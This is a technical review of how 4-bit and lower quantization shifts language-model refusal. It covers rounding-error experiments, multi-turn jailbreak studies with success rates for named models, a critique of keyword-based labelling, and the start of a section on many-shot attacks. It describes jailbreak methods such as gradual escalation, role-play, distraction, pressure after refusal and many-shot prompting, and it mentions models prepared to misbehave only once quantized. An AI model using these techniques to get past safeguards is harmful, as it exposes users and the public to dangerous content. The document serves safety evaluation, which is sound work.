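There are two main explanations for why audits of quantized models disagree about refusal. The first is that refusal is easily disturbed, so in a given model any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would shift it in the same direction. The audits would then disagree because they tested different models. The second is that the direction depends on exactly which weights were rounded up and which were rounded down.

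In a study of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, Kaya tested these explanations by giving models artificial errors of the same size as the real rounding error. Kaya preregistered the main tests. The standard 4-bit build comes from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. This build rounds weights in groups of 64 and uses 4.5 bits per weight.

### Two models move in opposite directions

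In one setting, the models received 562 harmful requests, and each reply was prefilled with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. In the other, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection and wrote their replies from the first token.

With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B was easier to exploit in its 4-bit build. The judge flagged harmful content in 18.0% of the original model's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit build's, a rise of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Based on human labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a much wider interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

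The human figure is imprecise because of how Kaya sampled the replies. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs where the judge had labelled the two builds differently, but only 50 of the other 461. The 101 pairs account for about 4.4 points of the rise. The other 15 points come from the sample of 50, where a single pair could represent about 16 prompts. With a third labeller, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, the rise was 11.0 points. All three labellers found a rise, but its size is uncertain.

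Llama-3.2-3B showed no net change in that setting, but its compliance on the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (10.3 points before rounding, interval 6.2 to 14.0). This build also refused more harmless requests written in the jailbreak style (15.2% compared with 9.5%), while it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. So it seems to have become more likely to refuse that style, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The result for harmless requests in the jailbreak style is exploratory, and Kaya did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

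Qwen3-4B showed no clear change in either setting. In an early test on 200 development prompts, its 4-bit build complied with jailbreaks 10.0 points more often than the original, but on the 400 new prompts the rise was only 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

### Why changed labels can leave the rate unchanged

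The 8-bit builds described earlier serve as a null comparison, in which nothing important should change. They predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Between 3% and 10% of their labels still changed, but those changes almost cancelled out.

When the model is given a compliant opening to continue, many of its replies are close to the boundary between continuing and refusing, so a tiny error can change the reply under greedy decoding. If roughly as many replies switch from refusing to continuing as from continuing to refusing, the refusal rate stays about the same.

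At 4 bits, with the opening supplied, labels changed for 101 prompts in Qwen2.5-3B and 104 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, 68 changed towards harm and 33 away from it. In Llama, 52 changed each way. Counting only the changes would make the two builds look about equally affected, although only Qwen became easier to exploit.

Random sampling of tokens changes labels about as often as 4-bit quantization does. When Kaya ran the original Llama model twice with sampling, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. The original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. Most of these flips would therefore occur even without quantization.

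Other tasks show the same pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) found that 8-bit quantization changed 5.0% of Qwen3-0.6B's multiple-choice answers, while accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reported that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score.

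Flips can still matter to users, and to operators who need consistent decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested models that choose one option from a fixed list, such as which department should handle a message. In one 4-bit build, 436 decisions became worse, although the net change was six questions out of 31,275. But the net shift is the better measure of whether a model has become easier to exploit, because new openings for an attacker may be offset by others that have closed.

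### Artificial rounding errors

To build the artificial errors, Kaya first calculated the real error, *E*, by subtracting each original weight from its 4-bit version. In the earlier example, the weights 0.02, −0.11, 0.40 and 1.40 rounded to 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.4, so their errors are −0.02, −0.09, 0 and 0.

The mirror image reverses every error, giving weights of 0.04, −0.02, 0.40 and 1.40. A shuffled version gives the same errors to different weights in the group, for example 0.02, −0.11, 0.38 and 1.31. A Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled to keep the total error in each row of weights the same size. Kaya also made versions with half and twice the real error. All of these are 16-bit models, not 4-bit ones. As a check, Kaya added the unaltered error to the 16-bit weights, and this reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points.

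The table gives the change in compliance from the original model, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
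| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the random versions hardly moved. The real 4-bit build was 5.8 points above that average in Qwen (interval 3.0 to 8.7) and 9.1 points below it in Llama (5.9 to 12.3). If each model responded to any disturbance in its own way, the random versions should have moved in the same direction as the real build. Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error.

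That conclusion does not mean that rounding is more disruptive than random noise. One Gaussian version raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, and one shuffled version lowered it by 7.3. Kaya's intervals reflect uncertainty about the prompts but not about which six random errors were drawn. By a rough calculation that assumes the six results follow a bell curve, a seventh random error would land at least as far from their average as the real one about 15% of the time in Llama and about 5% in Qwen. A real 4-bit error may be much like another random draw, except that everyone who downloads the build gets the same one.

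Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found something similar with a harmless trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The trained models named the panda as their favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for control models. Two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, had errors of nearly equal size, but HQQ raised this rate to 61–67% while NF4 lowered it to 28–30%.

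Masud and Shefa then shuffled the HQQ errors in four ways. Depending on the shuffle, the gap between trained and control models ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original size, a wider range than the two real methods produced. For models trained on text that openly praised pandas, the gap varied less, from 0.64 to 1.19 times its original size. Developers train refusal openly too, so it may be less fragile than this hidden preference, but the open and hidden training also changed the weights by different amounts.

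*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that rounding activations to 3 bits destroyed almost all of a model's ability to continue a repeated pattern, while Gaussian noise of the same size left 68% of it. Randomising only the signs of the rounding errors gave the same result as the noise. Rounding turns every value smaller than half a step into zero, so it consistently removes weak signals. The similarity between rounding and noise for weights may therefore not extend to servers that also round activations.

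### Half the error, about half the effect

The scaled versions give stronger evidence that the pattern of the error matters. If the errors are small, the change in the compliance rate should be close to the sum of the effects of the individual weights:

shift ≈ *a* × (*g*₁*E*₁ + *g*₂*E*₂ + …).

Here *E*₁ is the error in the first weight, *g*₁ is the effect on the compliance rate of raising that weight slightly, and *a* scales the error, with 1 giving the real error, ½ giving half of it and −1 reversing its sign. Although each reply is either compliant or not, the share of compliant replies across hundreds of prompts can change smoothly.

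Under this approximation, halving the error should halve its effect, and reversing the error's sign should reverse the effect. The effects of random errors should cancel out on average, though any one of them can be sizeable. The results broadly fit these predictions. For each unit of *a*, compliance rose by 4.6 points in Qwen (interval 3.3 to 5.9) and fell by 7.2 in Llama (5.6 to 8.8).

The fit is not perfect, since the mirror images moved the models at most about half as far as the real errors did. Half the difference between the real and mirror results gives the part of the shift that reverses with the error, +4.6 points in Qwen and −7.0 in Llama. The rest, +1.6 and −3.3 points, stays the same when the error is reversed. The first explanation may therefore be partly right for Llama, because up to a third of its drop could be a general response to disturbance. Llama's three shuffled versions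 also shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift.

The half-size error lowered Llama's jailbreak compliance by 5.8 points but raised the model's perplexity on its own harmless replies by only about 0.5%. A perplexity check would probably miss this change in refusal too.

### Decision margins and the number of flips

Several studies from 2026 try to predict flips from the margin, the gap between the scores of the two leading options. The simplest model treats rounding as random noise added to that gap. If the original margin is *m* and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

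probability of a flip = Φ(−|*m*|/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a margin of 0.03 and noise of 0.05, the chance of a flip is about 27%. For a margin of 0.15, it is about 0.1%.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score replies during training or help choose between them. Between 89% and 100% of flips occurred where the margin was less than twice σ. The formula somewhat overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method. It was less accurate when chat models acted as judges. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because some high-confidence decisions also flipped.

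In ordinary text, random noise predicts the number of decision flips well. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models, including copies with Gaussian noise in their weights. Compression moved the margins much as noise of equal strength did, and it narrowed close margins about as often as it widened them. Felicio cautions that two methods that change the same number of decisions may still differ in how much harm those changes do.

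Other results fit the noise model less well. Blagojevich and Sunderland describe a study by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama in which quantization shrank margins roughly in proportion to their size. The fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates in 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone cannot reverse a decision, because a positive margin stays positive, but it lets smaller noise reverse it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested the same idea on a single small decision model and found almost no shrinkage at 4 bits. The model's margins shifted down by 0.43 on average, with random variation around that shift.

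Razan and Shivam, cited by Kaya, compared how evenly spread random weight noise and real 4-bit error affect refusal. They looked only at margins for the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted fewer flips between refusal and compliance than 4-bit rounding caused, and the refusals that failed were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

Noise with no preferred direction could in principle still make a model less safe. A model that refuses nearly everything has many refusals that could turn into compliant replies but few compliant replies that could turn into refusals. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that choose software tools, where quantization mostly increased mistakes the model already made and only 0.18% were new. The random versions in Kaya's study are a direct test for refusal, and their average effect was close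 to zero. However, the original models in those tests already complied with 18% and 45% of prompts, so a model that complies with only 1% might respond differently.

Margins therefore help predict how many decisions will change and which ones, but a net shift also requires something else, such as an effect that moves many prompts in the same direction. The downward movement in *Sirius-Tiamat* is one such effect. Kaya's two shifts may be as well, though Kaya did not measure margins.

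### Movement along the refusal direction

The refusal direction is an obvious place to look for a shared shift. The audit of 51 builds measured only whether this direction rotates. Kaya measured how far each model's state moves along it just before the model began or continued its reply.

In Qwen2.5-3B with the opening supplied, 4-bit rounding moved the state 0.80 units away from refusal, and the mirror image moved it 0.13 units towards refusal. In Llama on the jailbreak prompts, rounding moved the state 0.13 units towards refusal, and the mirror image moved it 0.13 units away. All four changes match the behaviour, so the results looked promising at first.

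However, other builds moved just as far with no matching change in behaviour. One Gaussian version of Qwen moved away from refusal by 0.66 without a clear rise in compliance. The real Qwen build moved further on jailbreak prompts, by 1.42, also without a clear change in compliance. Doubling Llama's error produced its largest drop in compliance but moved its state away from refusal. Across all builds, the correlation between this shift and compliance was −0.44 in Qwen (not significant) and −0.54 in Llama (barely significant), so this measurement can't replace a test of the replies.

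### Why Q4_K_M moved neither model

Kaya also compared Q4_K_M models with 16-bit models, running both in llama.cpp. Qwen's compliance changed by −1.2 points (interval −4.4 to 2.1) and Llama's by +2.5 (−0.8 to 6.0). Both intervals include zero, so neither shift appeared in this test.

The extra bits do not explain this for Qwen. Q4_K_M uses 5.00 bits per weight, but an mlx-lm build that also uses 5.00 bits still raised Qwen's compliance by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M did change the labels on 15.8% of Qwen's replies and 11.5% of Llama's. The most likely reason is that it rounds the weights differently, which produces a different error whose effects on individual prompts happened to cancel. In the formula above, the individual products can be large while their sum stays near zero.

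This describes the result but doesn't explain why the effects cancelled, and other formats show that such cancellation is hard to predict. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's shift but not Llama's. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged ordinary text prediction more than any other usable format in the study. It barely changed Qwen's behaviour with the supplied opening, yet it lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16.0 points. Q4_K_M also did little harm in the 51-build audit, which is mildly reassuring, but its rounding error could still have a harmful effect in another model.

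### What the experiment can establish

Across the three models, two clear shifts in opposite directions show that 4-bit rounding does not always weaken refusal or always strengthen it. Three models are far too few to show how often 4-bit rounding shifts refusal, or how a model with hundreds of billions of weights would respond. Kaya also ran the artificial errors in full on only two models, each in the setting where its refusal had already shifted.

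Kaya used greedy decoding for the main tests and tried random sampling only when the compliant opening was supplied, so Llama's drop on jailbreak prompts might be larger or smaller in a service that samples. Most replies reached the 128-token limit, but tripling it in a check on 150 prompts per setting did not remove either shift.

Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only replies with the supplied opening. Kaya did not know which build had written each reply, but another person might have labelled some replies differently, especially those that the limit cut off. No human checked Llama's drop, which rests on labels from the judge and Llama Guard. The drop was smaller, at 7.2 points, with Llama Guard's labels. The direction is therefore fairly secure, but the exact size depends on the labeller.

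The 8-bit builds showed no significant shift after correction, which is probably the most useful practical result. Where memory allows, 8 bits is the safer choice for these models. At 4 bits, the evidence supports testing the exact file that users will run.

### Checkpoints prepared to misbehave

All of this concerns rounding errors that nobody chose for their effect on behaviour. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that someone can also prepare and release a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after a user quantizes it, including at 8 bits.

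## Ten thousand conversations: multi-turn attacks on quantized models

Most of the experiments so far scored a model's reply to a single request. In a chat, an attacker can lead up to the request over several messages or keep pressing after a refusal. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 139* (2026) covers 10,600 such conversations with quantized models. It concludes that quantization changes the success rate of every type of attack tested, but was not shown to help multi-turn attacks more than direct requests. The report tested only four models, too few to settle that comparison, and its scoring is unreliable enough to cast doubt on several of the reported success rates.

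### Why earlier turns can weaken a refusal

A chat model writes each reply as a likely continuation of the conversation, using only the conversation's text, which includes its own earlier replies. If those replies were cooperative, another cooperative reply fits the pattern better than a refusal. The supplied openings in Kaya's tests exploit the same tendency within one reply, and many-shot prompts exploit it with a long series of invented exchanges.

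*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,053 test conversations of 3 to 10 turns, built around seven kinds of attack. Gradual escalation moves in small steps from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Role-play relies on the model staying consistent with a character it has already accepted. An attacker can also spread a harmful intent over several turns, using neutral descriptions and pronouns, so that no single message looks harmful. Other attacks wrap the request in an unrelated creative task to distract the model.

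### How often multi-turn attacks succeed on current models

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published tests of 15 closed models from five developers. Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of just under 100 conversations.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models (range) | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
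| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Multi-turn attacks usually succeeded more often than single prompts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was an exception. It was among the less resistant models to single prompts and the most resistant of all 15 to multi-turn attacks. Cisco used different attacks for the conversations and the single prompts, so the gap for each model depends on the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns. In *Proprietary Problems*, the full report on these tests, Conley and Chang (2026) argue that single-turn rates alone may not be enough to guide security decisions. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn success rates 2 to 10 times the single-turn rates, reaching 92.8% for Mistral Large-2.

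Attacks that adapt to the model's replies can succeed even more often. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports success rates of 96% to 100% against six of ten frontier models, and 42% to 78% against the other four. Turning on extended reasoning cut the success rate against one model in that study from 97% to 42%, and Cisco saw a similar drop for Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Some newer models are much harder to exploit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models tested.

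An outside tester can't change the precision of a closed model, so measuring the effect of quantization requires open weights.

### Four models at six precisions

Banterhearts tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B in six GGUF formats, running them all in Ollama with greedy decoding. The test included no 16-bit builds, so Q8_0 serves as the baseline. The lab sent each of 50 harmful requests, drawn from ten categories, in eight ways. One way was to ask directly, and another, as a control, put harmless chat before the request. The other six were scripted attacks of four or five turns: two forms of gradual escalation, distraction, role-play, step-by-step narrowing, and intent spread over turns.

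This gives 9,600 conversations. The user's messages were scripted in advance and did not adapt to the replies. An attack counted as successful if a keyword rule found no refusal in the reply to the final request. Each figure below is an average over 400 conversations, covering all eight methods.

| Format | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 1.75% | 43.25% | 5.75% | 18.50% |
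| Q6_K | 1.75% | 39.25% | 6.75% | 23.25% |
| Q5_K_M | 3.75% | 42.75% | 2.75% | 14.75% |
| Q4_K_M | 5.75% | 55.50% | 3.25% | 26.25% |
| Q3_K_M | 9.75% | 53.75% | 0.50% | 56.00% |
| Q2_K | 61.50% | 83.75% | 3.75% | 44.00% |

By this measure, Llama-3.2-1B resists most attacks until the last step, with successful attacks rising from 7 at Q8_0 to 246 at Q2_K. Qwen2.5-1.5B is easy to exploit at every precision, while few attacks succeed against Llama-3.2-3B at any precision. Llama-3.1-8B is easiest to exploit at Q3_K_M. It is the largest model but not the safest, and Cao and colleagues also found it among the weaker of 19 models in multi-turn tests. Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference between models when they rounded the cache to 4 bits, which reversed six of Qwen-2.5-7B's eight multi-turn refusals and none of Mistral-7B's six.

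The choice of model explained 18.3% of the variation in outcomes, precision 6.7%, and the attack method 0.8%. Averaged over all models and formats, distraction succeeded most often (32.3%) and one of the gradual escalation scripts least often (19.9%). Direct requests succeeded 23.5% of the time. The scripted attacks had a much smaller advantage than Cisco's conversations or the adaptive attacks, perhaps because a fixed script can't respond to what the model writes.

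Harmless chat before the request made no clear difference, and attacks that used it succeeded 22.6% of the time. Whether the model goes along with the attack's set-up seems to matter more. In the distraction test of Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q3_K_M, the model accepted the set-up in 35 of 50 conversations and complied with the harmful request in 32 of those 35. It complied in only 4 of the other 15. This is consistent with earlier cooperation making later compliance more likely, but the model may instead refuse some topics more readily throughout the conversation.

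### Do multi-turn attacks gain more from quantization?

Banterhearts ran a separate analysis of variance for each of the eight methods to test whether success rates differed between precisions by more than chance would explain. All eight gave *p* below 0.0001. But each analysis pooled the four models, and a collapse in one or two of them is enough to produce this result, so it does not show that quantization affected every method in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, distraction and role-play never succeeded at any precision.

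Precision had the largest effect on direct requests, where it explained 15.3% of the variation in outcomes. The published rates show the same pattern within each model. In the table below, "multi-turn" is the average of the seven methods with more than one turn, including the harmless-chat control.

| Model | Direct, Q8_0 | Direct, Q2_K | Multi-turn, Q8_0 | Multi-turn, Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
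| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 68% | 1% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2% | 60% | 49% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 90% | 19% | 37% |

Quantization changed the success rate of direct requests more than that of multi-turn attacks in all four models, although the difference was small in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K, direct requests succeeded more than twice as often as the average multi-turn method. Multi-turn attacks had a large advantage only in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they already had it before heavy quantization.

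To test the difference, Banterhearts fitted a straight line to attack success against bits per weight for each combination of model and method, giving 4 slopes for direct requests and 28 for multi-turn methods. On average, removing one bit per weight raised direct success by 7.9 percentage points and multi-turn success by 5.4 points. Welch's test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave *p* = 0.702, so Banterhearts rejects the claim that quantization amplifies multi-turn attacks in particular. Applying the test to the published slopes gives a *p* of about 0.60, which leads to the same conclusion.

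But this test could have detected only a very large difference. The four direct slopes range from a 17-point rise per bit removed in Llama-3.1-8B to a 4-point fall in Llama-3.2-3B, so their average is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes runs from multi-turn success rising about 11 points per bit faster than direct success to rising about 16 points per bit slower. The test would have had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference were at least about 18 points per bit, or more than 80 points between Q8_0 and Q2_K. That is larger than any rise in the table above, where the largest is 76 points, for direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

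Comparing direct and multi-turn slopes within each model makes better use of the data. With only four models, though, the interval for the difference still runs from multi-turn success rising about 7 points per bit faster than direct success to rising 12 points slower. Straight lines also fit the results poorly, because refusal drops suddenly at Q2_K in Llama-3.2-1B, and an attack that already succeeds 98% of the time at Q8_0 has little room to rise. The data show no sign that quantization helps multi-turn attacks more, but they cannot rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

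The report's equivalence tests also do not support its claim that neighbouring formats are not interchangeable. None of the 160 tests could show that two success rates were within 3 percentage points of each other, but with only 50 conversations behind each rate, that was almost certain even if the formats behaved alike. If both formats had a true rate of 10%, chance alone could move the measured difference by about 10 points.

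### A 49-fold "amplification"

Banterhearts also calculates an amplification ratio, which divides the success rate of a multi-turn method by that of direct requests for the same model and format. The highest is 49, for the distraction attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q8_0 and again at Q6_K. This looks alarming, but the same calculation at Q2_K gives a very different number:

- Q8_0: 98% / 2% = 49
- Q2_K: 100% / 60% ≈ 1.7

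The ratio falls by 97% from Q8_0 to Q2_K, even though both success rates rise, because the model refuses almost every direct request at Q8_0 but no longer does at Q2_K. Someone who compared formats by this ratio would wrongly conclude that heavy rounding had nearly solved the problem.

The ratio is also very imprecise, because the 2% is one conversation out of 50. If one more direct request had succeeded, the ratio would have been 24.5, and if none had, it would have been infinite. The difference between the two rates is easier to interpret. Distraction's success rate was 96 percentage points higher than that of direct requests at Q8_0 and 40 points higher at Q2_K.

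Banterhearts Research Lab uses the 100% figure in its later synthesis as leading evidence that Q2_K is catastrophic for safety. But the attack succeeded in 49 of 50 conversations at Q8_0, only one fewer than at Q2_K, and its success rate at Q3_K_M was just 72%. An appendix to the synthesis gives a "worked example" in which the attack's success rate climbs steadily from about 20% at Q8_0 to 100% at Q2_K. The lab does not explain why the Q8_0 rate was 98% in the original report. The appendix also counts compliance at any turn as success, while the original counts only the reply to the final request.

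Other results in the same experiment show the effect of Q2_K much more clearly. The success rate of one escalation script rose from 34% to 100% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0% to 86% in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Pressure after a first refusal

In another 1,000 conversations, Banterhearts made the same 50 requests directly and, when the model refused, sent up to eight follow-up messages. These included appeals to authority and emotion, moral arguments, and rewordings of the request. The table gives the number of conversations in which the model later complied, out of those in which it first refused. This test did not include Q5_K_M.

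| Model | Q8_0 | Q6_K | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8/47 | 4/48 | 34/46 | 33/41 | 16/16 | 95/198 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5/49 | 4/49 | 36/48 | 38/45 | 3/20 | 86/211 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9/37 | 13/38 | 13/41 | 24/48 | 41/44 | 100/208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43/43 | 33/33 | 32/32 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 118/119 |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 118 of 119 conversations, including all 43 at Q8_0, so heavy rounding can't be the cause. At that precision the model refused 86% of direct requests, which would look fairly good in a single-turn test.

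In the two smallest models, the change comes between Q6_K and Q4_K_M. Llama-3.2-1B yielded in 8% of conversations at Q6_K and 74% at Q4_K_M, and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 8% and 75%. Both models initially refused about as often in either format. If this result is real, it is probably the most important in the report, because Q4_K_M is a popular format and a test with direct requests would miss the problem.

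Qwen2.5-1.5B yielded in only 15% of conversations at Q2_K, but those conversations covered only the 20 of 50 requests that it still refused. These were probably the easiest to refuse, so the low rate does not mean that its refusals had become firmer.

Banterhearts summarises these results as "persistence slopes", but the published values match the share of conversations in which the model complied. It counts three of the four models as evidence that refusals become less durable at lower precision. The interval for one of the three, Qwen2.5-1.5B, includes zero, so only Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B show a clear trend.

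The test also counts a refusal as broken if just one reply, out of as many as eight, lacks a recognised refusal. If a model refused every time but the keyword rule missed one refusal in ten at random, the model would still appear to give in during 57% of eight-reply conversations (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57). In Llama-3.2-1B at Q4_K_M, the rule found refusals in 79% of follow-up replies, so a typical "broken" conversation had only about two replies out of eight that counted as compliant. A few missed refusals could produce much of that result. They are less likely to explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B at Q8_0, where the rule found refusals in only 19% of follow-up replies.

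### Two labellers that rarely agree on compliance

After the experiment, Banterhearts also had a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B at Q8_0, label the replies. The judge and the keyword rule agreed on 65% of the 12,562 replies compared, with a kappa of 0.10, barely better than chance. The original report compares one judge with the keyword rule and explains that an earlier judge's labels were overwritten, but the later synthesis describes this kappa as agreement between two judges.

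The report notes that its main results do not depend on the judge, because it calculated them all from the keyword labels. That is true, but it leaves those results resting entirely on the keyword rule. It also publishes enough information to work out what the judge would have found in the 9,600 scripted conversations. If the rule labels a share *a* of replies as compliant and the judge a share *b*, the agreement expected by chance is

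*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The published agreement and kappa determine *p*ₑ, and the success rates give *a*, so only *b* is unknown. At Q8_0, *a* is 0.173 and *p*ₑ is 0.794, which makes *b* 0.051. The values in the last column below come from this calculation and reproduce the published kappas to within rounding.

| Format | Complied (keyword rule) | Agreement | Kappa | Complied (judge, calculated) |
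|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 17.3% | 81.5% | 0.103 | 5.1% |
| Q6_K | 17.8% | 79.8% | 0.082 | 6.6% |
| Q5_K_M | 16.0% | 80.0% | 0.004 | 6.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 22.7% | 75.9% | 0.082 | 6.6% |
| Q3_K_M | 30.0% | 69.3% | 0.037 | 4.7% |
| Q2_K | 48.3% | 54.4% | 0.061 | 8.1% |

Average attack success rose by 31 points from Q8_0 to Q2_K when the keyword rule labelled the replies, but by 3 points when the judge did. The judge agreed with the rule on only about one in ten of the replies that the rule labelled compliant. The synthesis gives these success rates a margin of about 15 points, but the rates from the two labellers differ by 40 points at Q2_K.

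The growing disagreement matters more than its average size. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show why. Let π be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that a rule recognises, and *c* the share of compliant replies that it correctly labels as compliant. With *f* for the original precision and *q* for the quantized one, the measured change in refusal is

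(*s*_f + *c*_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (*s*_q − *s*_f)π_q − (*c*_q − *c*_f)(1 − π_q).

If the rule makes the same errors at both precisions, only the first term remains. The errors can then shrink a real change but cannot create or reverse one, as long as the rule is better than chance. If the errors change with precision, the other terms can make an effect appear where none exists.

That may have happened here. If the judge's labels are correct, the keyword rule detected 84% of refusals at Q8_0 but only 53% at Q2_K. This drop would account for 28 of the 31 points, and a real change in behaviour would account for less than one point.

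The judge's labels may well be wrong too, because the judge is a small model from the same family as one of the models tested, and no person checked either set of labels. Still, the keyword rule has clear weaknesses in this kind of test. It counts an attack as successful when a model plays along with a story without refusing, even if the model writes nothing harmful. In the audit of 51 builds, the rule also missed most of the refusals that a judge found in Mistral-7B's GGUF files.

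Known faults in keyword rules could add to the problem. Abbas and colleagues found that one such rule missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe or placed after a long preamble. It recognised 33% of the refusals in a sample chosen partly to include these faults, and 60% of those outside the groups chosen for that reason. A corrected version recognised 80%. Using the corrected rule on eight small models, they measured a 4.7-point drop in refusal after 4-bit quantization. When they calibrated the results with human labels, they estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

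Banterhearts' own rule had the apostrophe fault, which its *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) corrected on 15 March, a day after the multi-turn run. Both reports cite the same version of the lab's code, so the multi-turn run may already have included the fix, but its report does not mention it. The fault explained only 5 of 49 changed labels in the batch experiment, so it probably does not explain most of the disagreement here.

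Llama-3.2-3B's low success rates are fairly credible, because missed refusals would inflate them. Both labellers found the most compliance at Q2_K, which supports the advice to avoid that format, though the size of the increase is very uncertain. The argument about the 49-fold ratio holds whichever labels are correct, and neither set of labels gives any reason to think that quantization helps multi-turn attacks in particular.

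The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B's peak at Q3_K_M is much weaker. The keyword rule counted 224 successful attacks on the model at that precision, but the judge confirmed only 32 replies as compliant across all four models, so it must have rejected at least 192 of the 224.

The results on pressure after a refusal are the hardest to assess, because the labellers agreed on only 31% to 47% of those replies, depending on the format. Occasional labelling errors can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's 118 failures, because so few of its replies under pressure were recognised as refusals, but a rule that regularly misses its way of refusing could. At Q4_K_M, where the two smallest models began to yield much more often, agreement across all four models was 33%. A person would need to read a sample of those conversations before anyone relied on the result.

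## Many examples and long documents: long-context attacks on quantized models

An attacker can also surround a harmful request with other text in a single, very long prompt. In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the real request comes last. The attacker can instead put the request after thousands of words of harmless text, hoping that the model's refusal training will have less effect that far into the prompt. Quantization could affect the two attacks differently, because harmless text lengthens the prompt without giving the model behaviour to imitate.

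Banterhearts' *Technical Report 140* (2026) tested many-example and long-document attacks on quantized models. Q2_K rounding made the attacks succeed much more often in most of the models, while formats from Q4_K_M upwards made no clear difference. How the attacker presented the examples often mattered as much as the precision, and some of the published success rates are hard to trust.

### Learning to comply from examples

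Many-shot attacks rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the attack in 2024. According to Schaeffer (2024), a co-author, it used hundreds of invented dialogues, worked on most large language models of the time and was hard to eliminate. Its success rate rose with the number of examples, following a power law (explained below).

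*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a simple account of why more examples help. It concerns models that accept images as well as text, but the basic formula does not involve images. Before reading any examples, the model gives a small weight λ to a harmful way of behaving and the rest to a safe one. Each example then shifts the balance:

log odds of complying = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + α₁ + α₂ + …

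Here α₁, α₂ and so on are the evidence from each example, positive for harmful examples and negative for harmless ones. If λ is 1%, the first term is about −4.6, so it would take 46 harmful examples with an α of 0.1 each to make compliance as likely as refusal. Similar examples add less because they partly repeat the same evidence.

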